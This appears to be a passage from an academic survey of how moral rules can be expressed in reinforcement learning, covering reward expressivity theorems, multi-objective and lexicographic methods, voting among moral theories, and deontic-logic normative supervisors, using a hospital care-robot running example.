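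Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is a quiet night, B an ordinary night and C a patient's death. Someone who would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the sake of quiet violates continuity. So do most lexicographic orders, in which a lower-ranked concern counts only between options that tie on every higher-ranked one. If the rule against accepting any risk of death also applied to relief, it would forbid sedation altogether, since every sedative carries some risk.

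The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, allows the reward to ignore history. If the same step comes before two different continuations, it may weaken the designer's preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step, but it can't reverse the preference. The two-patient rule breaks this condition because giving at the second bed is better than withholding there if the agent gave at the first, and worse if it withheld at the first.

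If preferences meet the first four conditions but not the fifth, a reward function still exists, but it may depend on the whole history. The first four conditions guarantee a utility for every history, so the designer can reward each step with the change in utility it brings. The reward function then only needs memory of the history, and a reward machine provides a finite amount of it.

Bowling and colleagues also assume that the designer judges policies only by the histories they produce. The designer therefore cannot fault a robot for how it would misbehave on a ward it never visits, or prefer a robot that sedates patients to relieve them over one that sedates them to keep them quiet, when both produce the same history. This assumption excludes judgements of character and motive from the theorem, independently of its five conditions.

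### Several concerns, risk and possibility

The axioms can be hard to apply to a particular rule. Skalse and Abate instead study three familiar kinds of task. They require a reward function to rank all policies correctly, because in a complex environment an agent rarely finds the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones. This standard is strict, so a designer who only needs the reward function to rank the best policy first will sometimes succeed where Skalse and Abate report failure.

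The first kind of task has several objectives, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the combined ranking of policies only if that ranking is based on a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Ranking policies by how the worst-off patient fares is not equivalent to using a weighted sum, unless the same patient always does worst. When the worst-off patient can vary, the robot's best choice may depend on which patient it has already helped, but a Markov reward does not depend on that history.

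The second kind involves caution about risk. A reward maximiser prefers a 50% chance of 11, worth 5.5 on average, to a certain 5. A cautious designer would want a reward function that ranks all trajectories in the same order but makes large totals count for less. Skalse and Abate prove that no such function exists when the discount γ is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. Any reward that keeps the order of all trajectories only rescales the totals and adds a constant, so the agent still prefers the gamble. The exception is environments in which each state can be reached by only one path, because the state then records the past.

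Skalse and Abate call the third kind modal, because it concerns what could happen. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can follow without ever returning. Much of what people mean by respecting someone's freedom has this form. A care robot that parks between a patient and the call button has done something wrong even if the patient never reaches for the button. In any one room, the designer can list the positions that block the button and penalise them. Skalse and Abate prove that some ordinary reward can express a modal task in any given environment, but that no single reward does so in every environment unless the modal part of the task makes no real difference. A label such as "button within reach" would apply in other rooms too, but somebody would have to write a program that works out what the patient can reach.

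### What a reward of −10 means

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that the numbers in a reward function are like words in a language. Even when they resemble a moral code, with −10 for a lie and −2 for rudeness, they have no meaning by themselves. Rewards combine into values, values rank policies, and the ranking is what the rewards mean. Two reward functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same way, much as an active sentence and its passive counterpart can describe the same event.

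On this view, an auditor should check which acts the agent would trade for others and ignore the size of a penalty, which depends on the scale of the rewards. A small addition to the rewards can greatly change which behaviour earns the most. Abel and Ho describe a runner who rewards herself for beating the previous day's time but has no penalty for slowing down, so her best plan is to alternate between slowing down and speeding up forever. Similarly, a robot that earns 5 for every apology and loses 2 for every rude act will learn to be rude and then apologise, because it gains 3 each time.

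Abel and Ho overstate the 2021 theorem. In their version, every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. The original theorem is only that such environments exist. The stronger version is false because, in an environment with a single state, the designer can always give a reward of 1 to the acceptable actions and 0 to the others.

Their account also has the awkward consequence that robots with different motives can have rewards that mean the same thing. This happens at the original bedside, where the robot that sedates for relief and the one that sedates for quiet rank all policies the same way.

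### Is reinforcement learning consequentialist?

In reinforcement learning, what the rewards are for is separate from how the agent combines them. People often overlook this distinction and call reinforcement learning consequentialist because the agent maximises a sum of future rewards.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent produced them, and deontological if it scores actions directly, as when a designer trains a system to imitate people. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed consequentialist objective will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. By their definition, a reward of −10 for telling a lie is deontological, since the agent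 loses 10 whatever happens next. The distinction is less sharp than the names suggest, because their outcomes can be whole sequences of observations, which might include a record of the lie.

Attaching the penalty to the act still does not produce a prohibition. Suppose each lie carries a penalty of 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and a nurse asks the care robot a question. If the robot answers honestly, two relatives will ask about the same matter five steps later, and it will lie to both because telling the truth would by then lose it even more reward. The discounted penalty for those two lies is 2 × 10 × 0.9⁵ = 11.8, which exceeds the penalty of 10 for lying to the nurse, so the robot lies to her. A strict prohibition forbids all three lies.

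A larger penalty for lying does not help, because it raises both sides of the comparison by the same factor. Lowering the discount factor γ below 0.5 does help if the robot can tell at most one lie per step. The penalty for a lie now is then larger than the discounted penalties for lying at every later step combined, which would only equal it at γ = 0.5 (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1). But with γ this low, the robot gives the future very little weight, and a patient's relief five steps away counts for at most about 3% as much as relief now.

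Another solution is to give the reward function memory, for example by using a reward machine that penalises only the robot's first lie. The penalty for lying to the nurse is still 10, but the penalty for lying to the relatives falls to 5.9 because the second of those lies is no longer penalised. The robot is therefore honest with the nurse. This solution is also flawed, because after its first lie the robot has no reason left to tell the truth.

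A discounted penalty also barely lowers the value of a policy that rarely breaks a rule. A robot that lies with probability one in a million at each step loses only 0.0001 in expected value, although it will almost certainly lie at some point if it runs forever. Subramani and colleagues prove that a small change to a policy can only slightly change its value under Markov rewards or reward machines. A temporal-logic rule such as "never lie" can instead give a robot that never lies a score of 1 and the robot that rarely lies a score of 0.

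Philosophers who "consequentialise" other moral theories, rewriting them as forms of consequentialism, count the act as part of its outcome and rank outcomes so that permitted acts have the best ones. The ranking can reproduce the prohibition on lying only if it is relative to the person choosing and the time of the choice. When I choose, the worst outcome is the one in which I lie now, even if my lie prevents several lies by others or by me later. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have defended rankings of this sort. For Portmore, their advantage is that they keep the attractive idea that it is never wrong to bring about the best available outcome, while agreeing with common moral judgements.

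Robert Nozick called such rewritings "gimmicky" in 1974. A related complaint is that the ranking explains nothing, since its author worked it out from the verdicts it is supposed to justify. Campbell Brown objects that if every theory were a form of consequentialism, the word would not distinguish any theory from another. He defines consequentialism more narrowly, so that the ranking must be the same for everyone and some act must always be right. Under this definition, theories that allow tragic dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, cannot be consequentialised.

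The dispute has limited importance for a designer, because a moral rule that can be rewritten in consequentialist terms may still have no reward function that expresses it. The two-patient rule, for example, is easy to consequentialise by ranking any outcome with unequal treatment lower, but no Markov reward on the original states expresses it. The prohibition on lying needs a ranking that changes with the time of choice, while an ordinary agent uses the same reward function and discount throughout. Tragic dilemmas cannot be represented if "right" means "selected by an optimal policy", since an MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy, so some action always counts as right. Using reinforcement learning therefore does not require assuming that only consequences matter, but it still involves trading one violation against another, as consequentialism does.

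### Value on acts and on outcomes in people

People may also store values for acts. In separate papers in 2013, the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett compared moral judgement with two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-based learner predicts what an act will lead to and evaluates the result. A model-free learner stores a value for the act itself, based on how it has turned out before. They suggested that model-based learning underlies judgements about consequences, and that model-free learning underlies the feeling that some acts are simply wrong. This would explain why people feel uneasy about firing a gun at someone even when they know the gun is fake.

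Suppose the care robot has learned from complaints that waking patients for a check is worth −5. The complaints then stop, and each check now earns 2. A model-based robot that knows this starts waking patients at once. A model-free robot that moves its stored value a tenth of the way towards each new reward goes from −5 to −4.3, then to −3.67, and needs twelve checks before the value becomes positive. If it avoids waking patients because the value is negative, it never learns that the reward has changed. The negative value came from past consequences, so enough rewarded checks would erase it, even though the robot's avoidance looks like a scruple from outside. A penalty written into the reward for the act itself would remain.

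Shiravand and André (2024), in *Human-Like Moral Decisions by Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build on this work with a simulated game. In each round, one agent, the producer, may produce a resource, and the other, the scrounger, may take it. If the producer produces nothing, both get the same low payoff. If the scrounger leaves the resource, the producer gains and the scrounger does not. If the scrounger takes it, the producer ends up worse off than if it had produced nothing, but the scrounger gains so much that their combined payoff is the highest possible. The agents swap roles at random. Some learn only from their own payoff, and others, called utilitarian, learn from the sum of both payoffs.

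In 20,000 simulations, two selfish agents mostly ended up producing nothing. With two utilitarian agents, the producer produced and the scrounger took the resource. When a selfish producer was paired with a utilitarian scrounger, the result depended on how the agents learned. If they learned only from the current round, production still collapsed. If they also credited their earlier decisions as scrounger with a discounted share of the current payoff, the producer mostly produced and the scrounger mostly left the resource alone, although taking it would have increased the total payoff. Shiravand and André call this the private property outcome and describe it as apparently non-consequentialist.

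Shiravand and André's second experiment suggests that selfish agents can appear to respect property without doing so on principle. The agents learned the value of whole strategies, such as "produce when producer, take when scrounger". With the original payoffs, they settled on producing and taking. When Shiravand and André lowered what the scrounger gained by taking, so that leaving the resource gave the highest total, the agents settled on leaving it. An agent that respected property on principle would have left the resource alone in both versions.

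## Combining several moral concerns with the agent's task

A designer usually wants an agent to respect several moral concerns while it does its task, and can combine these concerns with the task in several ways. Suppose the care robot can now also sit with the patient or give a partial dose. Its task is to bring relief, and the moral concern is the risk of serious harm from the drug.

| Action | Relief | Chance of harm |
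|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0% |
| Sit with the patient | 2 | 0% |
| Small dose | 5 | 1% |
| Half dose | 8 | 4% |
| Full dose | 10 | 10% |

Let Vᵢ(π) be the expected return of policy π on concern i. A summed reward gives each concern a weight wᵢ, and the agent maximises w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + …. If each percentage point of risk cancels 2 units of relief, the small dose scores highest, at 5 − 2 × 1 = 3. Sitting scores 2, waiting and the half dose score 0, and the full dose scores −10.

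A vector reward keeps the concerns separate, so each policy has a list of values (V₁(π), V₂(π), …). One policy beats another only if it is at least as good on every concern and better on at least one. Sitting beats waiting, but no other pair of options can be ranked this way, so somebody still has to choose among the remaining four. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) recommend vector rewards for settings where people hold different values.

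A lexicographic order ranks the concerns, so the agent maximises V₂ only among policies that maximise V₁. If safety comes first, only waiting and sitting with the patient are left, and the robot sits because that brings more relief.

Under a constraint, the agent maximises V_task(π) subject to harm(π) ≤ δ, where δ is the limit on harm. With a limit of 4%, the robot gives the half dose. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein) takes this approach with systems that complete a task while following an ethical framework.

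In a vote, each moral theory i has a credence Cᵢ, the designer's degree of belief that the theory is correct. The agent takes the action a with the largest total C₁v₁(a) + C₂v₂(a) + …, where vᵢ(a) is theory i's vote for that action. Suppose a theory that counts only relief has a credence of 0.6 and a theory that counts only harm has a credence of 0.4. If each theory's single vote goes to the action it ranks highest, the full dose beats sitting by 0.6 to 0.4.

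The designer can get the other results from the summed reward by changing the weight on risk. A weight of 4 selects sitting, 0.5 selects the half dose and 0.1 selects the full dose. This is not always possible with other numbers. If the half dose brought 6 units of relief instead of 8, no weight would select it, because it would need a weight below 1/3 to beat the small dose and above 2/3 to beat the full dose. A risk budget of 4% would still select it unless the robot may choose at random, because giving the small dose two-thirds of the time and the full dose otherwise has the same average risk and brings 6.67 units of relief on average.

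### What a single number leaves out

Knoks and Slavkovik offer a way to judge such designs. They ask whether deontic words such as "right", evaluative words such as "good", and the vocabularies of fittingness and reasons can describe each part of a reinforcement learning system:

| | Deontic | Evaluative | Fittingness | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State–action pair, locally | yes | yes | yes | no |
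| State–action pair, globally | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Policy | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reward signal | no | yes | no | yes |

A pair is judged locally by its own reward and globally by whether it belongs to the optimal policy. Crossing a cold corridor may be locally bad for the robot but globally good, because the patient is at the other end. The first row seems overstated, because Knoks and Slavkovik explain "right" and "fitting" only through the optimal policy, which gives neither word a local meaning.

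Their criticism that a single reward allows an act to be good in only one respect applies to the summed reward above, which scores both the half dose and waiting as 0. A vector reward distinguishes the two, giving (8, −4) for the half dose and (0, 0) for waiting.

How moral concerns are combined with the agent's task affects what the agent can explain. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish an overall verdict, such as "right", from the contributory considerations behind it, such as a promise or a danger. They favour designs that can explain the verdict by these considerations. They also treat morality and self-interest as separate domains, each needing its own reward function. In their view, an agent's behaviour counts as moral only relative to a moral reward function. They apply this standard to three systems but do not regard it as decisive.

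### Pac-Man and the ghosts

*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) trains an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, a rule that stands in for a moral one. The agent earns 10 points for each dot, 200 for each ghost it eats and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point for every step and 500 if a ghost catches it. It can eat ghosts only for a short time after swallowing a capsule. The agent has to learn the rule from examples of play.

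The examples came from another agent, which lost an extra 1,000 for each ghost it ate and made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. From 100 demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning inferred a weight of 0.003 for a dot, 0.055 for winning, −0.971 for eating a ghost and −0.234 for losing. A policy trained on these weights ate 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,269 points, compared with 1,676 for a policy trained on the ordinary game rewards.

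A third component, the orchestrator, selects which of the two policies moves Pac-Man at each step. It learns from a sum that gives weight λ to the inferred reward and 1 − λ to the game's reward, including the future value of each. When λ was at most 0.215, the agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. Such a sharp switch is unsurprising with a weighted sum. Noothigattu and colleagues rescaled the inferred weights to match the game's, which makes the ghost penalty about 930. If only immediate rewards counted, this penalty would cancel the 200-point bonus for eating a ghost at λ = 200/1,130, or about 0.18.

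At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator used the game policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, then the constrained policy while the ghosts were edible. The main reason for this design was that an observer can see which policy is in use at any moment.

The 2019 version of the work is titled *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*. Knoks and Slavkovik reply that there is no principled basis for calling any of the agent's behaviour moral. The system has no moral reward function, because the inferred reward combines rewards for dots and victories with the penalty for eating ghosts.

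This verdict seems too harsh, since the inferred reward is a sum of four terms and one of them is about ghosts. A designer could take that term alone as the moral reward, and any policy that eats no ghosts would then be right. (Knoks and Slavkovik give the weight for winning as 0.5507, ten times the figure in the 2018 version, which makes the reward look more mixed than it was.)

They still have a point, because the ghost term combines the game's reward with the moral penalty. For each ghost it ate, the demonstrating agent gained 200 points from the game and lost 1,000 as the penalty, a net loss of 800. To isolate the moral part, the designer would have to remove the 200, but inverse reinforcement learning doesn't reveal how much 200 points is on the scale of the inferred weights. Although the system learned to avoid ghosts, it inferred the wrong proportions. For the demonstrating agent,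 eating a ghost was 1.6 times as bad as losing the game, whereas the inferred weights make it 4.1 times as bad.

### Strict priority

Some designers do not want any amount of task reward to outweigh a moral concern. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives learning algorithms for this case and proves that they converge. Its example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, in which not harming people ranks above obeying orders. A single reward cannot always express such a ranking, as the earlier theorems on Markov rewards imply.

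Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out which preferences require strict priority. They build on a theorem Melvin Hausner proved in 1954. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not necessarily continuity, every option still has a utility, but that utility may be a vector whose entries are compared in lexicographic order.

To apply this to sequences of events, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called memorylessness. It requires that each event either leaves the preferences about what follows unchanged or makes everything that follows irrelevant. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is then

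u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where r(e) is a vector of rewards and the matrix Γ(e) replaces the discount factor. The matrix lets a higher-ranked concern affect the value of a lower-ranked one, but never the reverse.

A further axiom, "Safety First", describes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe one. Two numbers are then enough to rank policies. The agent first minimises the probability of the unsafe outcome and then, among policies that tie, maximises ordinary expected utility.

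Strict priority therefore violates continuity, so it allows no rate of exchange between safety and relief. A budget for harm violates independence as well, as in the earlier example of the ward that did best by tossing a coin between two drugs. With a budget, the best fixed policy may also depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that with lexicographic rewards, some non-random policy is best from every state. Their proof assumes that the agent discounts every concern, but their Safety First model does not discount the probability of safety, so the theorem as stated does not cover it.

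Strict (lexicographic) priority and a budget of zero lead to the same behavior when a risk-free policy exists. Shakerinava and colleagues give the example of a route past a danger zone. An agent using either method goes around the zone, while an agent with a summed penalty cuts through it to save distance. If every route carries some risk, no route satisfies a budget of zero, but an agent with strict priority takes the least risky route.

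The lower-ranked concern may rarely matter, because exact ties are rare. If the care robot's learned estimate of harm is 0.0001% for sitting and 0 for waiting, it waits, although the difference may be only an error in the estimate. Some algorithms therefore treat options within a set margin as tied. Others stop counting a concern once its total reaches a threshold. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier threshold methods had no guarantees and sometimes never reached the goal. The usual step-by-step calculation of values fails with a threshold, because the best next action depends on how much the agent has already collected. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only concerns that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon.

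### Ordered values with a guarantee

In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) give each value its own reward and rank the values. They then use linear programming to design an environment in which the agent is sure to learn behaviour that respects the ranking. In their example, a self-driving vehicle's behaviour depends on the ranking of safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own objective). *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) also formalises moral values before designing the environment.

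A designer can guarantee such behaviour even with a single summed reward, because in any one finite environment a large enough weight has the same effect as strict priority. At the bedside, any weight above 3 on each percentage point of risk makes sitting the best choice. But if the hospital introduces a painkiller with a 0.1% risk and 4 units of relief, the weight must be above 20 for sitting to remain the best choice. The guarantee therefore holds only for the environment for which the designer calculated the weight.

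Knoks and Slavkovik rate this approach highest of the three. Separate rewards can represent different kinds of moral reasons, and a policy can be right or wrong relative to the whole reward vector. They first object that a fixed ranking gives each concern the same relative importance in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner promise, but a promise may sometimes matter more than someone's welfare. A designer could partly answer this by dividing the values more finely, such as by ranking serious harms above serious promises and serious promises above minor harms. But the list would soon become long, and someone would have to decide which promises are serious.

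They also object to treating achievement as a moral value, arguing that a designer who ranks it above any genuine moral value is training the agent to act immorally at times. This argument is less convincing for the vehicle, whose achievement is presumably taking people where they want to go. Ranking a passenger's arrival above their comfort is a choice between two of the passenger's interests, and calling arrival the vehicle's self-interest makes the choice look worse than it is.

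### Cake or Death

All these methods assume that the designer knows which values are correct. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) drops this assumption. It uses a partially observable MDP, in which the agent has to infer the hidden part of the state from observations. The hidden part includes the "true" ethical utility function.

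One example is Stuart Armstrong's "Cake or Death" problem. An agent believes there is a 50% chance that baking people cakes is ethical and a 50% chance that killing them is. Baking a cake is worth 1 if baking is ethical, killing three people is worth 3 if killing is ethical, and the wrong choice is worth 0. The agent can also ask a companion which is ethical, without penalty.

| Policy | Expected value |
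|---|---|
| Bake | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Kill | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is ethical | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 |

The agent asks the question. In Armstrong's original version, it could have a motive to avoid the answer because its goal changed with its beliefs. This version removes that motive by keeping the goal fixed and changing only what the agent knows about it.

Knoks and Slavkovik approve of the true utility function because it gives moral words something to refer to. They object that the agent learns only one of the morally optimal policies, and that this policy is moral only incidentally, since the agent chose it for its expected reward. Neither objection seems strong. An agent needs only one right policy to act rightly. The reward it expects is also moral reward, and an agent that does not know what is right can hardly do better than act on its expectations. They fairly remark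 that the example rests on a very odd moral theory, though Armstrong's puzzle is plainly a joke.

A more serious problem is that the agent kills when it can't ask, because killing has an expected value of 1.5 and the alternative only 0.5. It would kill even if it thought killing had only a 26% chance of being ethical, since 0.26 × 3 = 0.78 and 0.74 × 1 = 0.74. If the penalty for asking were more than 0.5, it would kill without asking. Abel and colleagues count it as an advantage that their agent avoids harmful ways of learning about ethics, such as horrible medical experiments, but the same property can lead it to act on a guess.

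Their second example concerns a robot that has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. It can take a short route through the fire, with a 70% chance of destruction, or a long, safe route during which the object may burn. The robot does not know whether its owner values it more than the object. Abel and colleagues conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask its owner. But their figures are inconsistent. When the owner prefers the robot, Abel and colleagues value the short route at 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11, which assumes that the object is saved only if the robot survives. When the owner prefers the object, they give 6.5, which assumes that the object is always saved. On the first assumption, the second value would be 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5. The long route, at 5.7, would then be better whatever the owner prefers, and the robot would have no reason to ask.

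### Letting moral theories vote

In "Cake or Death", killing wins because the theory that favours it uses larger numbers, although nothing shows that 3 units under one theory are worth three times 1 unit under another. Ecoffet and Lehman study this problem with versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. In their small gridworlds, X people stand on the main track. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch that diverts the trolley or, in some versions, push a large man into its path. Two theories score each outcome:

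| Version | Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Do nothing, so the trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Classic | Switch, so it hits 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing, so it hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Double | Switch, so it hits 2 people | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |

The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, and the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes. Under the deontological theory, pushing the man scores worse than switching the trolley to another track. This follows the doctrine of double effect, because his death is the means of stopping the trolley. The gridworld does not represent means or intentions, so Ecoffet and Lehman encode the doctrine in the −4 they assign to pushing him.

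Suppose X is 5 and each theory has a credence of 0.5. If the agent adds the scores, switching in the classic version is worth −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 and doing nothing is worth −2.5, so it switches. Multiplying every deontological score by 10 does not change which acts or gambles that theory prefers, but switching is now worth −0.5 − 5 = −5.5, so the agent does nothing. Its decision therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

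Ecoffet and Lehman therefore propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not its scale. In their first method, Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory. All the programs start with the same budget of votes, which they can cast for or against any action at any step. The agent multiplies the votes by the theories' credences and takes the action with the highest total. Each program learns to cast its votes to get the best results according to its theory.

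In the classic version, the theory with the higher credence always won, whether X was 2 or 10. With only one decision to make, neither program gained anything by saving votes. When each episode contained two trolley problems and the programs had no information about how many lives the second would involve, they sometimes saved votes for it, so the number of people affected the result. In the double version, Nash voting chose either pushing or doing nothing, and almost never the compromise of switching. It sometimes chose the compromise when the programs had trained without information about which theory they would face.

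The second method, variance voting, does not let the programs vote tactically. The agent takes the action with the highest total of

Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

over all theories i. Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected total score of the action under theory i, and μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions. To get σᵢ, one calculates how much Qᵢ varies between actions in each state, averages this variance over the states the agent meets, and takes the square root. Multiplying a theory's scores by 10 also multiplies σᵢ by 10, so the vote stays the same.

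If the classic version is reduced to a single choice and X varies evenly from 1 to 10, the utilitarian σ is about 2.6 and the deontological σ is 0.5. With two people on the track, the agent switches only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 84%. With ten people, 37% is enough. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, variance voting also responded to the number of people, and it chose the compromise in the double version when the credences were close.

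Adding a "doomsday" action that scores −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the deontological one exposes its weakness. The action is never the best choice under either theory, but in the simplified calculation it raises the utilitarian σ to about 140 and the deontological σ to 4.5. With ten people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism required for it to prevail rises from 37% to 78%. The agent can therefore let more people die just because a much worse action is available. Nash voting did not have this problem. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem suggests that no voting method will avoid every such flaw. It shows that a non-random method cannot both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one predetermined voter always decides.

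Choosing a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, avoids Arrow's theorem but is dangerous over many steps. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours a catastrophic action and the agent draws a new theory at each step, it has a 63% chance of taking that action within 1,000 steps.

Another of their experiments shows a problem that arises only in sequences of decisions. A guard protects the large man, so the agent must lie to the guard before it can push the man. Standard Q-learning, a common method for learning the values of actions, calculates each theory's values as if every later action will follow that theory. The utilitarian vote for lying is then too strong, because it includes the benefit of a push that the deontological theory may block. The agent often lied and then did not push, which is worse than doing nothing under the deontological theory and no better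 under the utilitarian one. Ecoffet and Lehman solved this by learning each theory's values from the actions the agent actually takes.

The experiments are more illustrations than tests. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, and Nash voting was often unstable. When it was, they show results from the stage of training that they thought best represented the equilibrium.

Variance voting also implies exchange rates between theories. Once every σᵢ has settled, it is equivalent to a summed reward in which each theory has the weight Cᵢ/σᵢ. These weights depend on the situations the agent meets, so two robots with the same credences could trade harm against honesty at different rates because they work on different wards. Ecoffet and Lehman mention that one could instead ask people for a common scale, or infer one from the choices people recommend, which would make the exchange rate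 a moral judgement that someone has to defend.

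## Writing norms as rules the agent must follow

The methods for combining moral concerns start from numbers, and someone has to justify how those numbers are weighed against each other. Hospitals and road authorities mostly write rules instead, such as "do not sedate a patient who has refused". A designer can give an agent these rules almost unchanged, provided the model has labels for the facts in them.

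### From labels to norms

Suppose the care robot's designer labels each step with facts such as "refused", "asleep" and "gives lorazepam" (a sedative). Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can express norms over these labels. O(p | q) means that p is obligatory when q holds, F(p | q) that p is forbidden when q holds, and P(p | q) that p is permitted when q holds. The ward's rule about refusal is F(sedate | refused). This is equivalent to O(not sedate | refused), because forbidding an action means requiring the agent not to do it.

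None of the labels is "sedate", so the designer also needs a constitutive norm, or counts-as rule, such as "giving lorazepam counts as sedating". *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives an example from driving. Drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. A human driver easily combines the two rules, but a self-driving car also needs the rule "turning right counts as proceeding", which makes the permission an exception to the ban. It also needs some definition of safety, such as "moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe".

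The designer can then enforce the norms with a filter, a penalty or a separate value function. At each step, a filter removes the actions that break a norm, and the agent chooses among the rest. A penalty lowers the reward whenever the agent breaks a norm. With a separate value function, the agent learns Q_R for expected reward and Q_V for expected violations, with each violation counted as −1. The agent keeps the actions with the highest Q_V and uses Q_R only to choose among them, so the two values are ranked in lexicographic order.

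A filter looks only one step ahead. In another of Neufeld's examples, a car comes to a road through private land that it must not enter. A filter stops the car at the boundary, so it has to turn back, whereas a car that had learned about the ban in training would have taken another route from the start.

A penalty lets the agent plan ahead, but a large enough reward outweighs it. Alcaraz considers multiplying the reward by zero after a violation instead, but this fails because it turns a reward of −5 into 0, which is a gain, and makes two violations no worse than one. He therefore prefers a separate Q_V, and recommends leaving it undiscounted in tasks that are sure to end. With a discount factor of 0.9, one violation now counts as −1 and two violations ten steps later count as −0.7, so the agent would choose the later two. Without discounting, it would break the norm once now to avoid breaking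 it twice later.

A filter would not permit that trade if any compliant action were available now, which makes it closer to deontological theories.

### Exceptions, conflicts and rules already broken

Suppose the ward adds a rule that the robot may sedate a patient who is pulling out a breathing tube. If such a patient has refused sedation, one rule forbids the robot to sedate them and another permits it. Most of the systems below treat the permission as an exception, so the prohibition does not apply. On another reading, which Alcaraz also describes, the prohibition still applies and the robot breaks it for a good reason, so the robot has something to apologise for, like the rescuer who missed dinner.

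Two norms conflict when the robot cannot obey both. For example, a robot may have to give a patient an antibiotic at three in the morning but also be forbidden to wake a sleeping patient. The designer can rank giving the antibiotic above letting the patient sleep. Under Neufeld's method, waking the patient to give the antibiotic then counts as fully compliant, although it breaks the lower-ranked norm. Neufeld finds this appropriate for a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child. It seems too lenient for a robot that created the conflict itself, for instance by giving the previous dose late. Neufeld leaves the difference between these two kinds of conflict to further research.

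A contrary-to-duty obligation specifies what the agent must do once it has broken a rule. Suppose the robot must visit bed 3 at midnight and must call a nurse if it does not. Calling the nurse is worse than visiting but better than doing nothing. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm drew attention to such obligations in 1963. They are hard to represent in any system that sorts actions only into compliant and non-compliant.

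### The normative supervisor

Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori introduced the normative supervisor in 2021. This separate module reads the labels of the current state and uses a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from rules, to work out what the agent may do.

The supervisor represents the norms in defeasible deontic logic, which has three kinds of rule. Strict rules hold without exception, such as "giving lorazepam counts as sedating" on the ward. Defeasible rules hold unless something overrides them, such as "if the patient has refused, do not sedate". Defeaters can block a conclusion but not establish one, such as the permission to sedate patients who are pulling out a breathing tube.

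At each step, the supervisor adds the current facts to these rules. If the only relevant fact is that the patient has refused, the prover derives that sedating the patient and giving lorazepam are both forbidden. The supervisor then removes lorazepam from the available actions, and the robot takes the remaining action with the highest value. If the patient is also pulling out the tube, the defeater blocks the derivation and lorazepam stays available. When every action breaks some norm, the supervisor scores each action by how much of the rule set it violates and allows only the least bad.

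In 2022 Neufeld used the supervisor during training as well. It checks each action the agent takes and returns −1 if the prover can derive that the action is forbidden, and 0 otherwise. The agent learns a separate value function from this signal. Neufeld proves that any other negative number would work as well as −1, because multiplying every penalty by the same factor does not change which policies have the smallest expected penalty. The size of the penalty therefore does not matter for an agent that gives compliance strict priority, but an agent that adds the two value functions together still needs a large enough weight on the penalties.

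In the case of the midnight visit, this signal penalizes calling the nurse as much as doing nothing. The supervisor includes a strict rule that taking one action counts as not taking any other, so the obligation to visit bed 3 forbids both alternatives. Each earns −1, so the robot has no moral reason to call the nurse rather than do nothing. Neufeld suggests making the penalty depend on how much of the rule set an action violates. Visiting would then earn 0, calling the nurse −1 for the missed visit, and doing nothing −2.

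### Pac-Man under supervision

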